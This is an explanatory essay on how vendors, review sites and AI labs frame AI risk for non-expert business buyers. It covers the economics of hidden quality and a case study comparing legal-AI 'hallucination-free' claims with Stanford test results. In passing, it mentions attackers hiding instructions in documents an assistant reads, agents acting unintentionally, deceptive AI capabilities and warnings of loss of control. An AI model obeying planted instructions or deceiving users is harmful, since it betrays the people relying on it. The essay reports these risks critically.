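# How commercial incentives shape reassuring narratives about AI risk for non-experts

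## Who tells businesses about AI risk, and what counts as reassurance

A reassuring narrative about AI risk is an account of what could go wrong with AI that leads its audience to worry less or check less, whether or not the account is accurate. Businesses hear many such accounts, often from parties that earn money when businesses adopt AI. Vendors sell AI models or products built on them. Consultancies install those products. Research firms such as Gartner rate technology and advise buyers, often with vendors among their paying clients. Trade media (publications, websites and podcasts for a particular line of business) carry vendors' advertising. The audience for all these parties is mostly non-experts, such as managers, board members, lawyers and shop owners, who must decide about AI but cannot test the technical claims they hear.

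### Where a small firm looks

An accountancy practice with twelve staff that wants an AI assistant to summarise clients' documents and draft letters might have nobody who could test the product properly, so the partners would ask around and search online. *Understanding technology adoption among UK SMEs* (Stratton, Whelan and colleagues, 2025), an Ipsos study for the British government, gives a fair idea of where they would look. Ipsos asked 866 small and medium-sized firms where they had sought information before their latest technology purchase. The most common source was technology review websites (22%), followed by trusted peers (16%), their existing IT provider (15%), the vendor's own website (15%) and their accountant (13%).

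That survey covered digital technology in general, and accounting and payroll packages featured prominently in it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked specifically about AI in 2024 and found a similar mixture of sources: 82% of small businesses said they were likely to turn to Google, 72% to other business owners, 71% to AI experts and 62% to social media. These are stated intentions, and a Google search leads to other sources, including vendors' pages.

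Review sites were the most popular source in the Ipsos survey, but many of them make their money from sellers. Capterra, a large review site, explains that it is free for users because vendors pay when they receive web traffic and sales opportunities, though it also lists vendors that pay nothing. Its rival G2 (2026) agreed in January to buy Capterra and two sister sites from Gartner, and promised vendors new "pay-per-lead offerings", in which they pay for each likely customer the site passes on. The advice site business.com, which publishes a *2026 Small Business AI Outlook Report*, discloses that it earns commissions from some companies it covers and says these relationships do not dictate its recommendations. These payments do not show that any particular review is wrong.

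IT companies and accountants can have a stake too, because they sometimes sell technology as well as advise on it. In the same survey, 15% of firms had bought their latest technology from their IT provider and 9% from their accountant. Peers usually have nothing to sell, but they may not know much more than the buyer does. One eight-person firm told the Ipsos interviewers that it had chosen its accounting software because similar businesses recommended it, then disliked it and switched.

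Buyers know they are in a weak position. The owners whom Stratton and colleagues interviewed were wary of overselling and had trouble finding unbiased comparisons, because much of what they found online came from suppliers or lacked the detail they needed. Few of them hired outside consultants. Larger companies rely on consultancies and research firms for much of the guidance that small ones get from accountants and review sites. The trade press reaches both, and several of the small firms had first learned of a new technology from an article or advertisement there.

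Sometimes a business gets AI without deciding to buy it. For *AI Adoption Among Small Businesses* (2026), Sanchez-Moyano, Holmes and Simms read more than 8,500 written answers that American small-business owners gave in late 2024 to a question about their use of AI. One complained that the firm's bookkeeping program "offers and inserts AI" and can't be set to stop. An owner who gets AI this way has no sales conversation in which someone may ask about risk. Another owner wrote of not knowing how to use AI and having "nobody to teach me".

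### How many firms have adopted AI

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) of how the world's largest companies talk about AI risk, cites the latest US Census figures on AI use. Among American companies with 250 or more employees, the share using AI rose from 33% in January 2026 to 42% by August. Across all US businesses, it was 22%. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of all businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026, and that 20% to 23% expected to use it within six months.

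Older Census numbers look much lower, partly because the question changed. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that the bureau used to ask about AI in "producing goods or services" and since November 2025 has asked about any business function, including marketing and office work. Even on the wider question, nearly four in five American businesses were not using AI in August, so sellers still have most of their market to persuade.

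### What could go wrong

For the accountancy practice, the risks come in several kinds.

- The assistant may hallucinate, that is, produce something false or invented and present it as fact: a tax rule that does not exist, say, in a letter to a client.
- Client data may leak, for instance because staff paste records into a tool whose provider keeps them or trains on them. One owner in the study by Sanchez-Moyano and colleagues wrote that AI "gets rights to your data once you let it in the hen house".
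- Outsiders may attack the system. They can hide instructions in a document that the assistant will read, or exploit its blind spots. Saeri and colleagues give the example of a retailer that uses an image model to process returned goods and loses money to fraudsters who have learned what the model misses.
- An agent, meaning an AI system that can act as well as write, may do something nobody intended, such as sending an email, changing a record or paying a bill.
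- The firm may be legally liable for any of this, to its clients or to a regulator. Several health-care businesses in the American study held back from AI because of the federal law on patient privacy.
- Beyond the firm are the risks to society as a whole.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists to assess 24 risks in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts rate anonymously, see one another's reasons and rate again. In the publicly available results, the five most severe risks were AI systems with dangerous capabilities (deception, weapons design, hacking), developers and states racing one another at the expense of safety, the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks, the concentration of power, and false information. For dangerous capabilities, the panel's average estimate was a 21.5% chance of catastrophic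 harm within five years if nobody adds new safeguards. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Those thresholds are far apart, and the researchers warn that a given expert may have had only one of them in mind. They also describe the percentages as a summary of expert belief, which is weaker evidence than a measured frequency.

The same panel judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable to these risks, and developers of general-purpose AI, governments and standards bodies most responsible for dealing with them. The accountancy practice is therefore exposed to harms it can do little to prevent, and it hears about them largely from the companies that could do more, or from those companies' business partners. Of the world's 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledge no AI risk in public.

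Business owners have sensible worries about AI. The Federal Reserve Banks' *2026 Report on Employer Firms*, a survey of 6,525 small employers, found that accuracy was the most common challenge among AI users, at 46%. In *AI Adoption Research*, commissioned by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, British firms named data security and accuracy as their main difficulties in using AI safely. Partnership on AI's *Moving from Theory to Action in AI Risk Management* cites a survey that roughly supports these worries. More than half of respondents from organisations using AI reported at least one negative consequence, though that count includes minor mistakes as well as serious harm.

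The owners can't tell how risky the product they are considering is. A respondent to a survey by the web-hosting company Bluehost admitted to "very little confidence in my ability to know what the right AI tools are". Owners therefore have to rely on someone else's assessment, which depends a good deal on how the risk is framed.

### Framing, and five ways to reassure

Framing means choosing which aspects of a matter to stress, so that the same facts suggest a different judgement. In the Federal Reserve Banks' figures, 46% of small firms that use AI name accuracy as a problem. A company selling AI audits could report that accuracy is the number one problem for these firms, while an AI vendor could report that most of them do not name it as a problem. Both reports would be true, but a partner in the accountancy practice who heard only the first would have a different idea of how carefully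 to read the assistant's letters than one who heard only the second.

Reassuring frames take five common forms. The examples below show how a salesperson might present each one to the practice and what evidence would be needed to support it.

| Form | What the salesperson might say | What would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The risk is small | "It hardly ever gets anything wrong." | An error rate measured on documents like the practice's own |
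| The product has solved it | "Ours looks everything up in your files, so it can't make things up." | Tests of the product with that safeguard switched on |
| The user can manage it by checking | "Just have someone read it before it goes out." | Evidence that a busy reader catches the errors |
| The risk is remote or speculative | "That's science fiction." | Expert estimates that the harm is very unlikely or far off |
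| The greater risk is not adopting | "Your competitors are already using it." | Figures on how many are, and on what the others lose |

The salesperson can use several of these reassurances in one conversation, even when they conflict. For example, if the assistant rarely made mistakes, reading every letter would waste a partner's time.

Remarks about other subjects often reassure businesses that AI risk is small. In June, the research firm IDC (2026) explained why small businesses do better with AI inside software they already own than with separate AI products. It wrote that the vendor is "already known and trusted" and the AI is "just a feature that gets switched on". This is plausible as a point about convenience. But a business may trust its bookkeeping vendor because the bookkeeping has been right for years, and that record doesn't show how often a newly added language model will invent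 a figure.

Workado's tool for telling AI-written text from human writing is an example of a product that supposedly solved the problem. According to the US Federal Trade Commission, the company advertised it as 98% accurate, but independent testing on general-purpose content found 53%. Random guessing would score 50% on an even mix of human and AI text.

Advice to check AI output is sound but limited. DSIT found that 84% of British businesses using AI apply at least some human input or checking, and 67% a significant amount, but the survey did not measure how many errors the checking catches. The advice also moves the work of checking, and perhaps the blame for errors, from the vendor to the buyer.

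Calling a risk speculative can be fair, because nobody has a track record from which to calculate the odds that AI will help someone build a biological weapon, and the Delphi panel's numbers are judgements. But an uncertain risk is not necessarily remote, and a speaker who tells a board that the worst outcomes are remote contradicts the average view of 272 specialists without mentioning it.

The risk-of-inaction frame is the message that the main danger for a business is adopting AI too slowly. It sounds like a warning, but it belongs with the reassuring narratives because a buyer who is afraid of being late has a reason to spend less time checking. Appalach AI's *2026 SMB AI Survey*, a blog post by a company that sells AI to small businesses, has "82% Invest" in its title and a section on why laggards "lose ground faster than they realize". The Census figure for all American businesses was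 22%. Different samples and questions may explain much of the gap, but a reader of the blog post would be unlikely to guess that the laggards are the large majority.

British buyers seem to have accepted the message. DSIT's survey found that 16% of businesses were using AI, but AI users told the department's interviewers in spring 2025 that most businesses already used it and that their own would fall behind without it. "Everyone seems to be using it", said someone at a small transport firm.

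### When reassurance outruns the evidence

Some reassurance is true. In the Ipsos research, 17% of small firms expected difficulty putting a new technology into operation, but only 12% of those using technology had found it difficult. The second figure probably leaves out firms that gave up. Even so, a supplier would have reasonable evidence for telling a nervous partner that installation usually goes better than people fear, and this would help the partner, since needless worry also does harm.

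Reassurance is unwarranted when it is stronger than the evidence the speaker had, or could easily have had, at the time. The speaker's motive does not affect this, since a vendor with every reason to play down a risk may be right, and a journalist with no stake may repeat something baseless. Whether the claim later proves true does not affect it either, so a claim that is right by luck can still have been unwarranted when it was made.

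American advertising law has worked on a similar principle for decades. Under a policy statement from the FTC (1984), an advertiser needs a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim before publishing it. The amount of evidence required depends, among other things, on the harm a false claim would do, the cost of getting the evidence and what experts in the field consider reasonable. An advertiser that publishes without this basis breaks the rule even if later evidence supports the claim, although the commission will often decline to bring a complaint in that case. The rule also covers implied claims if the reading is reasonable, which is useful for a sentence like IDC's that makes no explicit statement about risk.

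The law deals with advertisers' objective claims about what they sell, so it would mostly not apply to a consultancy's essay on the future of work or a trade magazine's column. The test does apply to these, with allowance for who is speaking. A vendor can run its own product on a few hundred realistic documents, and a columnist who can't do that can still ask who ran the vendor's test and on what documents.

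By this standard, Workado's 98% figure is easy to judge, because trying the tool on some ordinary blog posts would have taken little effort. Appalach AI's 82% is less clear. The Census figures are free to look up, so the answer depends on whether the company told its readers how its sample differed from American businesses as a whole. IDC's remark is harder still to judge. A vendor's reputation is real evidence about its support and billing, and perhaps its security, but almost no evidence about hallucination, and IDC did not say which it meant.

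The test is hard to apply for two reasons. AI models change quickly, so last year's error rate may overstate the problem today, and a speaker who relies on it can be unfair to the product without making anything up. Outsiders also rarely see what a company knew privately, so most judgments have to rely on what was public at the time. This makes vendors' claims about hallucination easier to judge than most when published tests exist.

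## Why sellers gain from reassurance, and when alarm pays better

Vendors know more than their customers about the quality and dangers of their products, and published tests reduce this advantage without eliminating it. A vendor also sees complaints and internal test results, and it can run another test whenever it likes. Economists call this advantage information asymmetry. Because of it, a company can gain from reassuring customers even when nobody there intends to deceive them.

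### What buyers pay when they can't see quality

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes a used-car market in which owners know whether their cars are bad, or "lemons", and buyers do not. Good cars and lemons therefore sell at the same price, which reflects the average car. Owners of good cars find that price too low and don't sell. The average car on sale then gets worse, so buyers offer less and more owners drop out.

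In Akerlof's example, this process stops all trade. Suppose cars range evenly in quality from 0 to 2, each car is worth its quality to its owner, and buyers value it at 50% more, so every car should be sold. But if the price is 1, only owners of cars worth less than 1 will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5, which buyers value at 0.75, so they refuse to pay 1. At any lower price p, the average quality is p/2, which buyers value at three-quarters of p, so nobody buys.

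The AI market hasn't vanished, but it has a milder version of the problem. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) applies the model to a market with both good AI products and lemons. Suppose a good assistant is worth $1,000 a year to the accountancy practice, a bad one is worth $200, and half of all assistants are bad. Partners who can't tell them apart should pay up to $600. A vendor that needs $700 a year to supply a good assistant loses money at that price. If it leaves, or stops paying for the work that made its product good, the share of bad assistants rises and the price falls again.

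A badge or test result helps the partners only if bad products carry it less often than good ones. If 90% of good assistants have the badge and 30% of bad ones do, three-quarters of the assistants with a badge are good, and the partners should pay up to $800 for one of them. If bad assistants carry the badge just as often, it is worth nothing, and the partners should again pay no more than $600. Much sales language is just as uninformative, because any vendor can write "accurate and secure" on its website. Economists call a message cheap talk when it costs nothing to send and the listener cannot check it. Such a message should not affect a buyer who thinks it through, but a vendor loses nothing by using it, and other buyers may believe it.

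A used-car buyer eventually finds out how good the car is, but buyers of some services can't judge what they got even afterwards. Economists call these services credence goods. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer's *Credence goods in the literature* (2020) reviews evidence on how experts behave in such markets. In one experiment, a patient who needed no treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 of them recommended treatment. In another, more than half of the repairs mechanics made during undercover visits were unnecessary. Insurance agents in India recommended a suitable life policy as rarely as 5% of the time, and tended to suggest policies that paid them higher commissions. These studies concern individual experts selling too much, so we can't infer from them how often software vendors mislead, but they do show that ordinary professionals use an information advantage when it pays.

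An AI assistant is partly a credence good. The partners will notice a letter with the wrong client's name. They may never notice a wrong tax threshold if the client doesn't query it, and they can't see whether the vendor really deleted the records they uploaded. Tracing a fault is hard too. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) gives the example of a car owner who can't establish why the brakes wore out early. A partner who finds a mistake in a tax return might not know whether to blame the assistant, the client's paperwork or the trainee who checked it.

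Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe two protections for buyers. Under liability, the seller has to deliver something that solves the buyer's problem. Under verifiability, the buyer can see which service the seller provided. In the theoretical model they start from, either one removes the incentive to cheat, provided that customers are alike and commit to accepting the expert's recommendation. A vendor that advertises accuracy but disclaims it in the contract and withholds its logs offers neither protection.

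### Why silence ought to look suspicious

According to a well-known argument, none of this should last, because honest sellers have every reason to prove their quality. Dranove and Jin trace the argument to separate 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. It concerns claims that buyers can verify, not cheap talk.

Suppose four vendors sell assistants that put a wrong figure in 2%, 4%, 6% and 8% of letters. If none of them publishes its error rate, buyers assume each has the average, 5%. The 2% vendor then publishes, because its rate is better than buyers assume. Buyers now assume the other three average 6%, so the 4% vendor publishes too. The last two average 7%, so the 6% vendor publishes, and buyers can infer that the remaining vendor has the highest rate. Economists call this process unravelling. If it worked reliably, a vendor that offered reassurance instead of an error rate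 would convince nobody.

Voluntary disclosure often fails, as Dranove and Jin show, because it needs strong assumptions, one of which is that proof costs nothing. When proof is expensive, only sellers well above the average provide it, and a vendor's silence could mean that it is bad, middling or simply small. An accountancy practice would want an error rate measured on documents like its own, which is a different and costlier test than a law firm or a shop would want.

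Buyers also have to interpret a seller's silence correctly. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game between people who held private information and people who had to act on it. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. The others were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback, and on average the informed players predicted this correctly. A firm that buys an AI assistant once every few years gets little such feedback.

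The argument also assumes that sellers know their own quality. A vendor that has never measured how often its model hallucinates has no bad figure to hide, and a duty to publish can discourage it from measuring. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that might run fewer studies of side effects if it had to disclose all the findings.

Sometimes disclosure hurts the best seller too. Dranove and Jin use this to explain why no cigarette maker wanted to discuss long-term harm, even if its own brand was less harmful than others. The news would have reduced demand for all cigarettes. Similarly, a vendor with a 2% error rate, lower than its rivals', could still lose a buyer who had assumed the rate was zero.

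A seller that publishes a figure once is also expected to publish the next one, which may be worse. This seems a real worry for AI companies, since new models from OpenAI and Anthropic come out every four to six weeks, according to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP.

Finally, a seller may not know what its audience wants to hear. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) examines this case. An assistant that declines to answer one question in ten might please a cautious law firm and annoy a busy shop, so a vendor selling to both could reasonably prefer not to mention how often it declines.

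Independent testers could solve some of these problems, but it matters who pays them. Dranove and Jin cite a model in which raters inflate their ratings more when more customers take ratings at face value. They also cite research on American smog inspections, where a garage can attract business through a reputation for passing cars easily.

### What candour costs the vendor

The incentive is easier to see with numbers. The following example is illustrative, and the figures are invented.

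A vendor knows that its assistant makes up a figure in about one letter in twenty. If the vendor tells buyers, it loses $20,000 in sales to rivals that keep quiet. If it claims that the assistant doesn't make things up, it loses nothing unless somebody exposes the claim as false, in which case it loses $200,000 in refunds, cancelled contracts and legal fees.

Suppose candour costs a vendor $20,000 and exposure of a false claim costs it $200,000. If the chance of exposure is 5%, the false claim costs $10,000 on average, half as much as candour. If the chance is 20%, it costs $40,000, twice as much. The two cost the same at 10%, the cost of candour divided by the cost of exposure. Below that, a vendor that considers only its own money will reassure.

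| What changes | Cost of candour | Cost of exposure | Reassurance pays below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (the starting point) | $20,000 | $200,000 | 10% |
| All the rivals promise accuracy, so candour loses more sales | $60,000 | $200,000 | 30% |
| The contract caps what customers can claim back | $20,000 | $50,000 | 40% |
| Exposure comes three years later, and the vendor discounts future losses by 20% a year | $20,000 | $116,000 | 17% |
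| Buyers distrust vendors that give no error rate | $5,000 | $200,000 | 2.5% |
| A few big clients would leave after an exposure | $20,000 | $1,000,000 | 2% |

Public tests, inquisitive journalists and regulators make exposure more likely, and regulators' penalties also make it more expensive. The credence problem makes exposure less likely, because customers can't expose errors they never notice.

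Now suppose the vendor hasn't tested its assistant and thinks its claim is as likely to be true as false. Only a false claim can be exposed, so the expected cost of making the claim is half what it would be if the vendor knew it was false. If a false claim has a 15% chance of exposure, the expected cost is $15,000, and the vendor makes the claim. A test would leave the vendor $5,000 better off on average, before paying for the test, because it would switch to candour if the claim proved false. So the vendor will test only if testing costs less than $5,000, even if customers would value the result far more. If the chance of exposure is 5%, the vendor would make the claim whatever the test found, so it would gain nothing from even a free test. The claim would still be unwarranted reassurance, because the vendor could easily have had the evidence.

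The calculation treats the company as one person. A salesperson who earns commission this quarter, and may work elsewhere by the time a customer complains, has a higher threshold than the company does. The example also involves a claim that someone can prove false, but a lot of reassurance is too vague to disprove. IDC's remark that the vendor is "already known and trusted" would be hard to expose as a lie. When exposure would cost the seller almost nothing, reassurance is profitable even if exposure is very likely, so we should expect sellers to prefer vague comfort to specific promises.

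### Why a company might advertise danger

The largest AI developers often warn about the dangers of AI, which this arithmetic doesn't predict. In June 2026, according to The Star, Anthropic warned of a possible "loss of control" if AI systems began to design their own successors, and OpenAI predicted that this stage would arrive by March 2028. Some critics think such warnings are a form of marketing, mainly because calling a product dangerous makes it sound powerful.

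According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the system card in which OpenAI described GPT-4's tests and failures included an alarming story about the model's behaviour but left out the prompts and help that humans had given it. Well-known writers repeated the story, and the magazine called this kind of publicity "the best advertising money can't buy".

Warnings that an AI system could threaten civilisation may reassure buyers by implying that it can handle routine work, such as a letter about tax. The critics offer no evidence that buyers draw this inference, and it would be a poor one, because a model's skill at hacking doesn't indicate how often it invents figures.

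Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *Tech Futures*, a column for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, connects the warnings with an older sales technique. In the 1970s Gene Amdahl, a former IBM engineer at a rival company, complained that IBM's sales staff spread "fear, uncertainty and doubt" among customers considering his machines. Kherroubi Garcia argues that AI companies use the same technique on their own products. OpenAI declined to release its GPT-2 model in 2019 over fears of misuse, and Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 because of what it could do. On this view, the companies want to persuade everyone that only the technology's maker can be trusted to handle it, or even to regulate it.

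Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, sees the industry's warnings of extinction as a diversion. Until 2023, governments that discussed AI risk mostly meant documented harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. Then executives began to talk about extinction, the president of the European Commission repeated their words, and a few months later she pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act. The order of events fits the theory but doesn't establish that the warnings caused the change. Kayser-Bril thinks executives more likely noticed that the story worked than agreed on a plan.

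Other critics suspect almost the opposite. According to The Star, David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" and argues that it wants regulation in order to sideline its competitors. The French AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued much the same. The idea goes back at least to 2023, when The Conversation quoted Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, calling licences for AI developers "a kinda moat". Critics therefore accuse the industry of using fear both to bring in regulation and to keep it out. Both could be true of different rules, since a large company might welcome licences that burden newcomers and dislike rules about present harms, but a theory that fits either behaviour is hard to test.

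In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might start bursting into flames and that it can do nothing while "less cautious" carmakers exist. He argues that if AI companies believe their warnings, they should stop building and try to stop everyone else. Otherwise, he says, they are frightening millions of people to enrich shareholders, a practice he calls "doom trolling".

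### The case that the warnings are real

Some of the people warning about AI had nothing to sell by doing so. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely, and put the odds of catastrophe at 10% to 20% (Fortune, 2026). Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, resigned in 2024 amid disputes over safety. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic after four months and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives". Resigning is a sacrifice, so it is better evidence of belief than a company statement. These resignations don't prove that the chief executives are equally sincere, but they make it unlikely that marketing departments invented the worry.

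Newport's dilemma also leaves out the companies' position that the danger is real but a company that stopped alone would only hand the lead to someone else. Anthropic has proposed a worldwide pause on the condition that no competitor uses it to get ahead. The Star notes that few people expect that condition to be met soon, so although the proposal may be honest, Anthropic gives up very little by making it.

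Alarm can hurt AI companies in ways their marketing departments would hardly intend. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described the AI labs that September as "in full panic" about public dislike of AI. Coxon's warning drew 142 million views, and within two days members of Congress from both parties were calling for action. Senator Ted Cruz, who usually argues loudly for racing China, said that guardrails were needed.

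Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputes part of that account. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), he says AI leaders' warnings are not the main cause of public distrust. He blames decades of suspicion of companies and governments, and the industry's failure so far to deliver benefits such as curing cancer. Amodei has an obvious interest in this view. It also weakens the best argument that his warnings are sincere, because if they do little damage to the industry's reputation, he risks less by giving them. The polls can't settle whether he is right, since people also dislike AI for its effect on jobs and electricity bills.

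Axios points out that the labs work with models weeks before the public sees them, so they often warn about progress that outsiders can't observe. Reassurance is hard to check for the same reason, so a board member can't verify Anthropic's fears any better than its promises.

Commercial motives also don't show how large the danger is. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that executives may well exploit talk of danger, but that this has no bearing on how smart machines would behave. Likewise, a vendor's interest in calm doesn't make its product unsafe. The Delphi panel of 272 specialists, which rated dangerous capabilities the most severe risk, is a better guide than any chief executive's statement.

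### Softer words, and who hears them

By 2026 some people in the industry wanted less alarm. *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, called some of the talk "not necessarily responsible". He said that extreme predictions had not come true and that companies should explain why AI will be good for people and their families. Days earlier, a man who feared that AI would cause human extinction had allegedly thrown a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. An NBC News poll had found that 26% of American voters viewed AI positively and 46% negatively. Lehane's concern about violence was reasonable, but the change of framing he asked for would also suit his employer.

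Airlines made a similar change long ago. Gioino (2026) describes in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* how carriers in the 1930s kept mountains, night flights and maintenance work out of their advertisements, in case they made people think of crashes. Pan Am broke with this practice in the 1980s and advertised its security during a wave of threats. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed one of its planes over Lockerbie, killing 270 people, and the industry permanently stopped using the word "safe". Gioino concludes that Amodei's talk of safety makes people think AI is unsafe.

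The comparison is imperfect. Airlines could drop safety from their advertisements partly because the compulsory briefing still covered it and regulators inspect every carrier regardless of its marketing. An accountancy practice choosing an AI assistant has neither protection, so a vendor's silence about risk would leave the practice knowing less.

Alarm and reassurance work best for a company when it can combine them by claiming that the technology is dangerous but its own version is safe. Sellers of security products have long relied on this pitch. The earlier figures show why it can pay. When the partners think that one assistant in five is bad, they should pay up to $840 for an unknown one and $1,000 for one they are sure is good, so a trusted vendor can charge $160 extra. If frightening news persuades them that half are bad, an unknown assistant is worth $600 to them and the trusted vendor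 can charge $400 extra. The alarm hurts every seller except the trusted one. But if the partners become frightened enough to do without an assistant, the trusted vendor loses the sale too.

According to Gioino, audiences react differently to Anthropic's talk of catastrophic risk. Engineers, corporate buyers and investors take it as a sign of diligence, and the company's emphasis on safety has assured businesses that its models are less risky than others. The general public mostly notices the danger. One Anthropic television advertisement opened on a burning house and showed rows of tombstones while a voice asked whether AI can be trusted. Altman said he had taken it for satire. Gioino has no survey that directly compares these audiences, so this is a plausible interpretation of how they react.

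Consumers also get plenty of plain reassurance. Mother Jones (2026) describes chatbot advertisements in which a ChatGPT user looks for a recipe that says "I like you, but want to play it cool" and a father asks Google's Gemini to help his daughter write a letter. The partners in the accountancy practice see these advertisements at home and the extinction warnings in the news. Neither is about client records or invented tax rules, so for those risks the partners depend on what vendors tell them when they come to buy.

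## What AI vendors tell buyers, and how the claims compare with tests

Legal research is an unusually good field for comparing vendors' promises about hallucination with test results. Lawyers have a professional duty to cite accurately, so vendors had to address hallucination directly, and university researchers have since tested the main products on hundreds of questions.

### What the vendors promised

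American lawyers had good reason to be nervous about AI in 2023, when a New York lawyer faced sanctions for filing a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have historically dominated the legal research market, and both were about to launch AI tools.

LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". *Legal RAG Hallucinations*, an early version of the Stanford study that tested this claim, quotes the line. Casetext, a start-up that Thomson Reuters bought in August 2023, told lawyers that its CoCounsel assistant "does not make up facts". Thomson Reuters said it avoided hallucinations "by relying on the trusted content within Westlaw".

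These claims rested on a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An ordinary chatbot answers from what it learned in training, like a student taking a closed-book exam. A tool with RAG first searches a database for relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question, which makes the exam open-book. This helps, but the search can return the wrong documents, and the model can misinterpret the right ones.

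In an example from *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the Stanford study, the researchers asked LexisNexis's tool, Lexis+ AI, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. It named a real case that another judge had decided. The answer was wrong, but the citation was "hallucination-free" in the sense LexisNexis intended because it linked to a genuine document.

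### The Stanford test

The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions. Eighty were general legal questions, including some from bar exam practice papers. Another 70 had answers that depended on the place or the date, for example because courts disagreed or had changed their minds. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The last 22 contained a false premise, such as a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on solar panels.

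The team preregistered the study by filing the questions publicly on March 22, 2024, before running them, so they could not quietly drop questions that the products handled well. They pasted each question into the products by hand between March and May 2024, and gave the same questions to GPT-4 without a legal database.

The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete. They scored every answer by hand, and another rater, using only their written rules, rescored 48 of the answers and gave the same label 85% of the time, so perhaps one label in seven is disputable.

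| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 19% | 62% | more than 1 in 6 |

All three products hallucinated less than GPT-4 did. The vendors were therefore right that RAG reduces the problem, and wrong that it removes it.

Hallucination rates also depend on which responses you count. Ask Practical Law AI and Lexis+ AI hallucinated in about the same share of all their responses, but Practical Law left most questions without a complete answer. If you count only accurate and hallucinated answers, about half of Practical Law's were hallucinated, against about a fifth of Lexis's.

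Many of the errors would have been hard to spot. Most lawyers would notice the mistake in one answer from Westlaw's tool, which said the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a point of federal law, something it can't do. But they would have to read the cases to discover that the same tool had summarised a ruling as the opposite of what the court decided, or that Lexis+ AI had presented a rule as good law while citing the case that overturned it. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that in ordinary use the Westlaw and Lexis tools produce text that "sounds reasonable" but often cite cases that don't support it.

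### What the vendors said back

The first version of the study, published in May 2024, covered Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's main research tool. Thomson Reuters objected, fairly, that Practical Law, a collection of guides and templates, was not meant for researching case law. The researchers answered that they had asked for the main tool three times without success, according to LawSites, a news site about legal technology. Thomson Reuters then gave them access, and the main tool did worse than Ask Practical Law AI. LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reports that the researchers suggested answer length as one reason. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis, so each contained more statements that could be wrong.

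LexisNexis said its own analysis showed a much lower rate, and that it had released a better version in late April, just after the test. Its chief product officer, Jeffrey Pfeifer, told LawSites that "linked" in the advertisement meant the user could click through to the source, and that a citation without a link was one the company could not validate.

That promise is coherent, but much narrower than what a busy lawyer would probably understand by "hallucination-free". Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could satisfy it by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question.

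Vendors could use the word "hallucination" narrowly or broadly. One Thomson Reuters executive seemed to use it only for invented cases and statutes, while another, in a press release, used it for any answer that sounds plausible but is completely false. Under the first meaning, a tool that misstates a real case hasn't hallucinated. The executive who told a podcast that RAG cuts hallucinations "to nearly zero" went on to say that his team didn't often see "a made-up case name or a made-up statute". Someone who saw only the phrase "to nearly zero", without the rest of the interview, would not have known which meaning he had in mind.

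The strongest reason for caution about the 17% to 33% range is that the researchers deliberately chose difficult questions to test whether RAG had solved the problem, so the range does not estimate how often lawyers get bad answers. They say only the vendors could know the true rate in everyday use. Neither company responded by publishing its internal figures.

I think the original claim of "hallucination-free" was unwarranted reassurance, at least as a buyer would ordinarily understand it. Six academics ran a reasonable test through the same web pages that customers use. The vendors owned the products and employed lawyers who could grade answers, so they could easily have had that evidence before they wrote the advertisements.

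### Newer tests

The Stanford figures are two years out of date. One reviewer on LLRX, a web journal about legal research, calls people who still cite the study against vendors in 2026 "foolish and cringe". LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), by a different writer, is gentler but agrees that the study covers older versions of the products.

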